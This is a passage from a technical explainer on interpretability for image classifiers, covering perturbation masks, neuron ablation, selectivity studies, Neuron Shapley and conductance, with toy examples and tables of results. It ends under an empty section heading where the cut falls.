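- Preservation: minimise λ × Σᵤ m(u) − f(m ⊗ x)

The first finds a small region whose removal sharply lowers the score, and the second finds a small region that is enough to maintain it. The constant λ sets the penalty for each pixel in the region.

That price is hard to set. In the toy picture, the best deletion mask hides all three pixels if λ is just below 0.5 and none of them if λ is just above it. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that different values of λ give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They fix the visible share of the picture, a, and maximise only the score:

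mₐ = argmax f(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks m that keep a share a of the picture

The method then searches for the smallest share of the picture that keeps the score above a chosen level. The resulting mask is called "extremal" because no smaller smooth mask keeps the score above that level. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than the whole picture, and deleting about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring all of it.

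When the mask area is two pixels, the preservation and deletion problems have different solutions for the toy picture. Preservation keeps x3 and either x1 or x2, which gives the full score of 1.5. Deletion removes x1 and x2, which leaves a score of 0.5. A map that shows only the preservation mask would mark one of the two interchangeable pixels as important and the other as irrelevant.

The table compares the four approaches. The number of runs for the sliding square is for a 64 by 64 pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the setting Petsiuk and colleagues used.

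| Method | Question it answers | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | Does the score need this part while the rest is visible? | 441 |
| LIME | Which weighted sum of visible superpixels best predicts the score? | 1,000 by default |
| RISE | What is the average score when this pixel is visible? | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Deletion mask (2017) | Which small region does the score need? | 300, each with a backward pass |
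| Extremal mask (2019) | Which small region is enough for the score? | 1,600 per area, each with a backward pass |

Six areas, as in the 2019 experiments, require 9,600 runs. That many runs is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In 2016, LIME took about 10 minutes per picture on the Inception network. Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar linear model, took 2.2 seconds with 1,000 runs of ResNet-101 in *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

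### The objection to masked pictures

A photograph with a grey square is unlike the photographs a classifier learned from. When the score falls, the network may have lost evidence for the class, or it may be reacting to the square. This ambiguity is the main objection to all these methods. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may get a high score for "balloon". In one of Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, the optimisation was supposed to delete a pole, but it drew sharp shapes in the sky instead, and the network no longer recognised the picture correctly. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup.

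These results are still true of the network, since it did give the altered pictures those scores. The dispute is over how much we can learn from them about the original picture's score.

Blurring is the simplest way to remove part of an image without creating sharp edges. Fong and Vedaldi found that plain colours and noise produced artefacts more easily than blur did. They also penalised jagged masks, optimised a coarse 28 by 28 mask instead of a full-size one, and randomly shifted the picture by a few pixels during the search so that no mask could depend on exact pixel positions. But blurring removes too little when the region is small. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and the rough shapes that remain, so an important region may appear unimportant.

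Inpainting replaces the hidden region with invented but plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses a generative network to fill the gaps in three methods: LIME, a sliding patch and the optimised masks of Fong and Vedaldi. The filled images look more natural, but the explanation then depends on a second network. If that network replaces a dog's face with another dog's face, the score would stay high and the map would show the face as unimportant.

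Vision transformers allow a third reply, because they can process any number of tokens. TIS, one of the methods that Schinagl and colleagues tested, removes the tokens of the hidden patches, so it needs no fill colour. The method does not work on ordinary convolutional networks, and its maps are no finer than the patches. The input is also still unfamiliar, since a network trained on all 196 patches has not learned to classify an image from half of them.

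The fourth reply is to swap in pixels from a real, matching picture. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, did this with ImageNet-9, a test set in which the object stays the same and the background comes from another photograph. Each pair consists of two complete pictures, and the difference between their scores measures the effect of the background. The study also revealed both pictures of each pair in stages, starting from the same blurred image, and tracked the difference between their scores. It sorted these differences into three groups:

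- Evidence has the same sign as the final difference between the complete pictures.
- Contradiction has the opposite sign.
- Fragility is any difference that appears on the way when the complete pictures get nearly the same score.

The study revealed the pairs in two ways, either sharpening the whole picture gradually or uncovering it region by region. For the 72 classifiers, the total response was nearly 80% larger when the pictures appeared region by region. Evidence barely changed, contradiction also grew by about 80%, and fragility more than quadrupled. The complete pictures were the same in both cases, so the extra response came from the partly revealed ones. This strongly supports the objection. The method of revealing the pictures also affects comparisons between models. Rankings of the classifiers by total response had a correlation of only 0.17 or 0.26 between the two methods, depending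 on the type of background. For rankings by evidence, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.77.

Paired pictures have limits. Most photographs have no matching partner, and an object pasted onto a new background may look odd. The result also depends on the partner, because replacing a meadow with a beach and replacing it with a street are different experiments. The staged reveal adds little if one only wants to know whether the background matters. The plain difference between the complete pictures scored 0.960 at separating predictions that relied on the background from those that didn't, and the evidence measure scored 0.930. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. You points out that this test favours the plain difference, since it defined reliance by how the prediction changed between complete pictures.

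### Searching for small decisive regions

Several recent methods look for a few regions that together decide the prediction. LIMA, a method by Chen and colleagues, divides the picture into 49 superpixels and ranks them one at a time, adding whichever region most improves a combined objective. The two largest terms reward regions that match the class when shown alone and regions whose removal destroys the match. Two smaller terms favour confident predictions and regions that differ from one another. To save time, LIMA fills the ranking from both ends, picking the least useful regions along with the most useful ones. This reduces the number of candidate sets from 1,225 to 805.

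The table shows their results for ResNet-101 on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Forward passes | Seconds | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80, plus 80 backward | 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.148 |
| RISE | 500 | 0.8 | 0.110 | 0.492 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| LIMA | 1,660 | 5.0 | 0.057 | 0.654 |

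LIMA has a large lead in insertion, but the comparison favours it. RISE had 500 masks here instead of the thousands that Petsiuk and colleagues used and, more importantly, LIMA's objective rewards nearly the same thing that the two tests measure. Chen and colleagues also report a third measure, the correlation between the importance of randomly chosen regions and the fall in the score when they are removed. LIMA scored 0.42 on this measure, below the plain gradient at 0.46 and HSIC, another random-mask method, at 0.58. Chen and colleagues caution that the measure may not fully capture quality, because a network's output need not be a simple sum of its inputs.

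Adding one region at a time also has a weakness, since it can place interchangeable pixels at opposite ends of the ranking. In the toy picture, the search might pick x1 first, which raises the score to 1, then x3, which raises it to 1.5, and finally x2, which adds nothing even though it is interchangeable with x1.

A step-by-step search can also miss regions that only matter in combination. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for a whole set of k regions at once. Its method, TRACE, draws many random sets of exactly k regions, keeps those with the highest scores, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. It outputs a single mask, which can also start a full ranking.

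On ResNet-101 with 64 regions, starting the step-by-step search from a TRACE mask raised insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of runs from about 4,080 to 3,730. Insertion rose more for PhaseWin, a faster search, from 0.804 to 0.821 with about 1,520 runs. But deletion got worse for the step-by-step search, rising from 0.130 to 0.142. This is probably because TRACE, by default, scores a set of regions only by how well the network does when given them. That score measures whether the regions are sufficient, while deletion is closer to a test of whether they are necessary. Gu and colleagues define a combined score for both, but it needs two runs per set instead of one. Users also have to choose k in advance, and the result varies somewhat between searches.

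A sufficient region may not explain the prediction. Gu and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about pictures, on questions the models had answered wrongly. Masks from TRACE turned 94% of one model's wrong answers and 96% of the other's into right ones. In those cases, the regions the masks kept held enough evidence for the right answer, which the model had not given for the whole picture. Explaining the original answer therefore also requires knowing what the rest of the picture contributed.

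### Learning the ranking

All these searches start over for every picture. Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network, AHA, to rank the pixels directly. During training, AHA proposes a heat map, the program removes and adds regions in the map's order, and the classifier's scores show how good that order was. Sorting has no useful derivative, because a small change in the map usually leaves the order unchanged. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft version of sorting, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks, so that ordinary gradient training can improve the map.

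The table gives their results for ViT-B/16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. MDA optimises the order of the patches separately for each photograph.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra training steps on the picture | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.55 |

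AHA is about 70 times as fast as TIS and roughly as good, and with a little extra training on the picture it beats TIS in both tests. But AHA was trained to do well on these tests. Schinagl and colleagues also multiplied each picture by its heat map and measured how much of the class score was lost. The average loss was 11.2% for TIS, 15.9% for AHA, and 12.5% for AHA with the extra training.

AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects more closely than patch-based maps do. Some of that precision may come from DINOv3, the large, separately trained vision network AHA is built on, rather than from the classifier. Each new classifier also needs its own AHA network and suitable training pictures. The objection to masked pictures applies to AHA too, because it learns from the classifier's scores for partly erased pictures. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion scores depend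 on what fills the gaps.

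## Switching neurons off

Ablation changes the network instead of masking part of the image. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose between grey, blur and inpainting to fill a masked region, but does have to choose an artificial value for the neuron.

### The procedure

For a single picture, ablation has four steps:

1. Run the network on the picture and record the logit of the class.
2. Choose a neuron k and a replacement value c. In a convolutional network, c replaces every value in the neuron's feature map.
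3. Run the network on the same picture again, overwrite the neuron's activation with c, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the new logit from the old one: Dₖ = F(x) − F(x with hₖ = c).

A positive Dₖ means that the neuron's activity raised the score. The researcher restores each neuron before testing the next one and does not retrain the network. Testing a layer of 512 neurons takes 512 extra runs per image, though each run can start from the altered layer.

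The table shows the results for the toy picture (1, 1, 1). The means are over the pictures (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

| Neuron | Activation | Fall in F if replaced by 0 | Mean activation | Fall in F if replaced by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| h2 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| h3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If each neuron is replaced with zero, the drops in score add up to the full score of 1.5. If each is replaced with its mean, they add up to 0.75, which is the score minus the average score of the two pictures. The totals match exactly only because the logit is a weighted sum of the three neurons.

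Removing h2 raises the score to 2.5. None of the heat maps shows this neuron separately. However, its effect on one picture isn't enough to tell what it does in general. Removing it changes nothing on the picture (1, 0, 0), for example.

Removing h1 lowers the score to −0.5, although no picture can produce a negative score in the intact network. The removal sets h1 to 0 while h2 stays at 1, a combination that no picture can produce because any picture that activates h2 also activates h1. An objection similar to the one against masked pictures therefore applies to removing neurons.

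Many studies measure accuracy over a test set instead of the logit for one image. Accuracy falls only when another class scores higher than the correct one. If the correct class leads by 4 points, removing a neuron that contributes 3 of them doesn't change the label, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the neuron contributed little.

### What a neuron responds to

Researchers often describe a neuron by what activates it. Class selectivity is one way of putting a number on this. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compute a unit's average activation for each class and then

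selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest the average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. The index can also be too generous, since a unit that responds equally to two classes out of 365 and to no others scores 0.99.

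Network dissection, from Bau and colleagues, compares units with objects, parts, materials and colours instead of classes. A segmentation program marks where each of 1,825 such concepts appears in the test pictures. For each unit, the researchers enlarge the feature maps to the size of the pictures and set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions. They then compute the overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU):

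IoU = (positions with both the concept and activation above the threshold) / (positions with at least one of the two)

Suppose aircraft cover 2% of all positions and half of the unit's 1% falls on them. The overlap is then 0.5 / (1 + 2 − 0.5) = 20%. The concept with the highest overlap becomes the unit's label.

Bau and colleagues examined VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its labels included "airfield" and "runway" but no label for aircraft. One unit in the last convolutional layer nevertheless matched aircraft with an overlap of 9.0%. Despite this low overlap, a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated ImageNet's two aircraft classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the class and the accuracy on everything else, so guessing gives 50%.) The concept's size also limits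 the overlap score. Because the unit's region always covers 1% of positions, a concept that covers more than 25% cannot reach an overlap of 4%, the cut-off in their summary of matching units.

### Does selectivity predict damage?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to the network. In three networks, they removed units one at a time by setting their outputs to zero, and measured how much the error on test images grew. In a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important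 than the rest.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods for understanding networks through their most selective units may be misleading. They measured selectivity for classes and noted that the result might not extend to selectivity for features such as edges or textures.

Their other experiments suggest that removing one unit often does little because networks that work well may depend less on any single unit. The researchers trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as the researchers removed more units. They also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled pictures, and the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

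Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy can hide large effects on individual classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds from their scene classifier lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally large classes, those two falls together lower overall accuracy by only 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

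They also confirmed the earlier result that removing selective units reduces overall accuracy less than removing other units. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about which kind of damage matters.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence that chance alone does not explain how much removing a unit hurts the worst-affected class. With 365 classes and only 200 test pictures for each, some classes will do poorly by chance. But when they mixed a layer's units into random combinations and removed one combination at a time, the worst-affected class typically lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit. They could also predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, with about 38% accuracy, from how the unit responded to the various classes or concepts.

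Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered another explanation for the negative correlation. Deeper layers tend to contain more selective neurons, but also more neurons that duplicate one another, so removing neurons there does less damage. Pooling all layers can then make selectivity look useless or harmful even if the more selective neurons within each layer matter more, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In their fully connected ReLU networks, removing the most selective neurons of a layer generally did more damage than removing the least selective ones.

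This can only be part of the explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and still found a negative relationship in the early ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only weak correlations in networks trained that way.

Bau and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts in the training pictures, then removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on other pictures. The top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them lowered the balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. If the network rarely mistook other scenes for ski resorts,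 it went from recognising about 63% of ski resorts to about 7%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

They also ran the opposite test, leaving only the top 20 units in the layer. Ski resort accuracy was still 77.7%, while accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. The pattern held for the other classes, each with its own top 20. Removing those units lowered balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that some units have specific, recognisable roles, since the same small group was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class.

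### Training against selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, α = −1 reduced ResNet18's average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, a related network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20, almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and on Tiny ImageNet a strong reward reduced it to about 25%.

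A network penalized for selectivity in individual units could still have the same selectivity in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combinations with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

The experiment shows that a network can classify well with little selectivity. But the penalty produces a different network, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The bed unit, for example, mattered for classifying bedrooms in the network that contained it.

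Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the final network, whereas starting the penalty at epoch 5 made little difference. In the trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random, except in the last part, where it did more. This fits the earlier studies, in which selective units seemed unimportant when researchers looked at whole networks, while the clearest examples of specialised units came from the last convolutional layer.

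### Redundancy

Ablating one neuron at a time misses the contribution of any neuron that another can replace, just as hiding one pixel at a time missed the contribution of x1 and x2.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed neurons from a digit classifier with only 30 hidden neurons. Removing two neurons together did more damage than the sum of the two separate removals. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third on its own lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a neuron that helps the network overall can make it worse at recognizing one class.

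Amjad and colleagues measured redundancy across a whole layer. In the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 neurons before classification failed completely, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time might therefore have concluded that none of them mattered.

Retraining after ablation tests whether the rest of the network can learn to do without the removed neurons. When Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a larger convolutional network, a single round of retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. This recovery doesn't show whether the original network used those filters, which is why most explanation studies don't retrain after ablation.

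### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, deal with redundancy by testing each neuron in many versions of the network from which other neurons have already been removed. They apply the Shapley value to neurons instead of pixels, dividing the network's accuracy among the neurons. Two interchangeable neurons then share the credit, even though removing either one alone may have no effect.

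Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in their main experiment, has 17,216 filters, far too many to test every possible set. Three shortcuts make an estimate feasible:

1. **Sampling:** The program removes the filters one after another in random order and credits each with the fall in accuracy when it goes. Averaging over many orders approximates the Shapley value.
2. **Early stopping:** Once so many filters are gone that accuracy falls below a set level, the program treats the network as dead and counts the remaining contributions in that order as zero.
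3. **Bandit sampling:** The program keeps a running average and a margin of error for each filter. It only continues to sample filters that could still be on either side of the cut-off for the top 100. The name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts.

The second and third shortcuts each reduced the work by roughly a factor of ten, but the values outside the top group are less precise as a result.

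Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Bau and colleagues also removed 20 units but hardly changed overall accuracy, because they took their units from one late layer and chose them for a single class. Ghorbani and Zou chose filters from all layers for their effect on overall accuracy, and many of their top 100 were in the early layers, where filters respond to things like white areas or vertical stripes. Every class depends on such features, so removing these filters affects all the later layers.

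Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that mattered to one class and got results similar to those of Bau and colleagues. They set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and ranked the rest separately for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. Removing the top 40 filters for a class made the network much worse at recognizing that class but left overall accuracy intact. These filters were more common in deeper layers. Ranking filters by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone was less effective at finding them, as one would expect if some filters are redundant. One of the important dumbbell filters responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include arms.

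### Repairing a network by removing filters

A filter with a negative Shapley value lowers performance on average, so removing it might improve the network. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on SqueezeNet, a small network trained to tell women from men in celebrity photographs. They computed the filters' Shapley values for accuracy on a second dataset, PPB, which has equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly.

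This is an impressive gain for a repair without retraining. However, PPB was used both to choose the filters and to measure the improvement, so a different collection of faces would be a harder test. After the repair, the classifier still performed worse on Black women than on average.

In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that adversarial attacks exploit to fool the network. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 reduced the success rate of one such attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74% to 67%. They warn that this is not a real defence, since an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack.

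Later work uses similar scores to decide where to edit a network. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes SHARPEN, a repair method. In one case study, SHARPEN compares a clean VGG16 with a copy that contains a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. The layers and neurons whose Shapley-based scores differ most between the two are the candidates for repair.

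### Zero or mean?

The studies disagree about the best replacement value. Morcos and colleagues compared the two usual choices, zero and the mean, on CIFAR-10 networks and found that zero did significantly less damage, so they used zero. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, but in a few of their cases the mean did slightly less damage. Ghorbani and Zou write of "zeroing out" filters but actually replace them with their mean to keep the average signal to the next layer unchanged.

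Two imaginary neurons suggest why neither setting a neuron to zero nor setting it to its mean always disturbs the network less. The first neuron's activation is always 5. The second detects something rare, and its activation is 10 on one picture in ten and 0 on the others, so its mean is 1.

| Neuron | Activation on an ordinary picture | Change if set to zero | Change if set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
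| Always active | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Rare detector | 0 | 0 | +1 |

If a neuron responds only to a rare feature, setting it to zero doesn't change how the network processes ordinary pictures, but setting it to its mean adds a weak false signal to each of them. These false signals add up when a researcher ablates hundreds of such neurons together. If a neuron's activation is constant, setting it to its mean is harmless, while setting it to zero is not.

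*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also covers image models, reports that vision transformers have a few activations that are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every picture. In a large transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, setting two of these activations to zero caused a significant drop in ImageNet accuracy, but setting them to their means had a negligible effect. Testing only with zero would therefore make them seem to be among the most important activations in the network, even though they carry almost no information about the particular picture.

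*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes information that varies between inputs and preserves information that stays constant. It is therefore a narrower test than zero ablation. This is usually better for explaining why one picture got its score, although the result depends on the pictures used to compute the mean.

Two other options come from research on language models. Resampling replaces the activation with its value on a different input, which keeps the value realistic but may add misleading information from that input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the activation with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

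Researchers still disagree about whether to set ablated activations to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) nevertheless used zero because using the mean gave more variable results.

The choice of replacement value matters most when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. In the language models studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the kept components preserved 33% of the predictions when the rest were set to zero, but only 3% when the rest were given resampled values. Zeros preserved more partly because they also removed components that worked against the prediction. Similarly, in the toy network, keeping only h1 and setting the other two neurons to zero raises the score from 1.5 to 2,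 because h2 no longer lowers it.

### Results from newer models

Recent experiments on transformers and related models support both sides of the old dispute. Small groups of neurons can matter a great deal, but we still can't reliably predict which neurons matter from what they respond to.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces groups of connected neurons that together represent a concept. Removing these groups from a CLIP vision transformer lowered classification accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81 points. The effect of removing well-chosen groups is therefore not limited to convolutional networks.

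Some other parts of modern models can lose many neurons and still work. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masked neurons in a model that describes pictures in words. The model stopped perceiving objects correctly only after losing 8% to 26% of the neurons in its image-processing part. For a dog, this meant 20,000 of 239,616 neurons. In the smaller component that passes visual information to the language model, masking 70 of 9,216 neurons had the same effect.

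Redundancy also hides effects when researchers test one part at a time. MambaVision is an image classifier with blocks whose internal settings adapt to the picture. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that freezing these settings in a single block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. Freezing them in all the blocks at once did a fifth to a third as much damage as disabling the blocks. In two blocks, most of the freezing experiments lowered accuracy but raised the average log-probability of the correct class, so the sign of the effect can depend on the measure.

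Singh and Krishna (2026) ran the clearest recent test of selectivity in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*. They studied a vision transformer for radar images, which often contain grainy noise called speckle. The model receives a quarter of the patches in a picture and reconstructs the rest, and speckle makes its reconstructions worse. They ran the model on a noisy picture and set selected neurons to the activations they would have had on a clean one, rather than switching them off.

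Restoring the 36 neurons that responded most selectively to speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Restoring 64 others, about 2% of the first MLP layer, recovered 44.1% of the lost quality. When Singh and Krishna kept the 36 selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of this gain remained. The gain also depended on the content of the restored values, since equally large changes taken from a different clean scene made the reconstruction worse. In land-cover classification, however, only restoring the whole first MLP layer clearly helped.

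Units can also be ranked by the size of their weights, without ablation. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights was related to the damage from removing it. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested single weights instead of whole units. At most about 25% of the largest tenth were also among the tenth whose removal hurt accuracy most. This doesn't refute the result for units, which combine many weights, but it is a reason to be careful with rankings made without ablation.

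Removing a whole neuron may also be too coarse. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that neurons in language models often respond to several concepts, each in a different range of activation. Changing a neuron only when its activation was in the range for one concept did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking it completely. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that neurons in an image model also mix concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In CLIP, these features matched attributes such as blond hair or a water background more cleanly than the neurons did, and researchers can switch them off in the same way.

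## Scoring neurons without switching them off

Ablation takes one run of the network per neuron, and testing neurons one at a time misses those that others can replace. Derivatives need less computation, because the backward pass that computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every pixel also computes it with respect to every hidden neuron. Most methods for scoring pixels therefore have a version for neurons.

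### Four measures

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) compares four ways to score a neuron's importance to one prediction. In the table, h is the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 to 1 while the picture fades in from a black baseline, as in integrated gradients. The last three columns show the results for the toy picture (1, 1, 1).

| Measure | Formula | h1 | h2 | h3 |
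|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | h | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | h × ∂F/∂h | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Internal influence | ∫ ∂F/∂h dα | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | ∫ ∂F/∂h × dh/dα dα | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

For a filter, one adds up the values over all positions of its feature map.

Scoring a neuron by its activation leaves out everything that happens after the neuron. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so h2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the logit.

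Gradient times activation matches the effect of ablating to zero here because the logit is a weighted sum of the three neurons. In other networks it can overshoot. Suppose the score is max(y − 1, 0) and the neuron y has an activation of 1.1. The score is 0.1, but gradient times activation gives the neuron 1.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues put the activation just below 1 in their version of this example, but the gradient there is zero.)

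Internal influence averages the derivative along the path but leaves out how much the neuron's activation changed. If we doubled the weights into h1 and halved its weight in the logit, the network would give the same score for every picture, but the internal influence of h1 would fall from 1 to 0.5. The sign can also be wrong. If a neuron without a ReLU goes from 0 to −1 and the score equals its activation, the score falls by 1, but the internal influence is +1.

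Conductance multiplies the derivative at each step by the change in activation at that step, which avoids all these problems.

### Conductance from the chain rule

Integrated gradients gives pixel i the attribution (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα. By the chain rule, the derivative inside the integral is a sum over the neurons j of any one hidden layer, provided that every route from the pixels to the logit passes through that layer:

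∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Each term of this sum gives the part of pixel i's attribution that passes through neuron j:

Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

The conductance of neuron j is the sum of Cᵢⱼ over all pixels. In the toy picture, h2 is active only in the second half of the path, so it contributes −0.5 through each of x1 and x2.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
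| x1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the same nine numbers across each row gives the heat map, and adding them down each column gives the neuron scores. Conductance therefore satisfies completeness in every such layer.

Dhamdhere and colleagues had trouble computing conductance for a large network and limited part of their study to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. On the straight path, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which pixel i changes with α. The sum over pixels is then, by the chain rule again, the rate at which the neuron changes:

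Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ = dhⱼ/dα

This gives the formula in the first table, which has no terms for individual pixels. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the activations follow as the picture fades in. To compute it, a program only has to multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step and add up the products.

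That path is usually not straight. Attributions can also be computed along a straight line from the layer's activations for the baseline to those for the picture, but the results can differ. Suppose a picture has one pixel x, the neurons are ReLU(x) and 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5), and the score is their product. At x = 1, both neurons and the score are 1. The straight-line method attributes 0.5 to each neuron, while conductance attributes 0.25 to the first and 0.75 to the second, which becomes active only when x passes 0.5. The straight line also runs through combinations of activations, such as (0.5, 0.5), that no picture can produce.

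### How well the scores predict ablation

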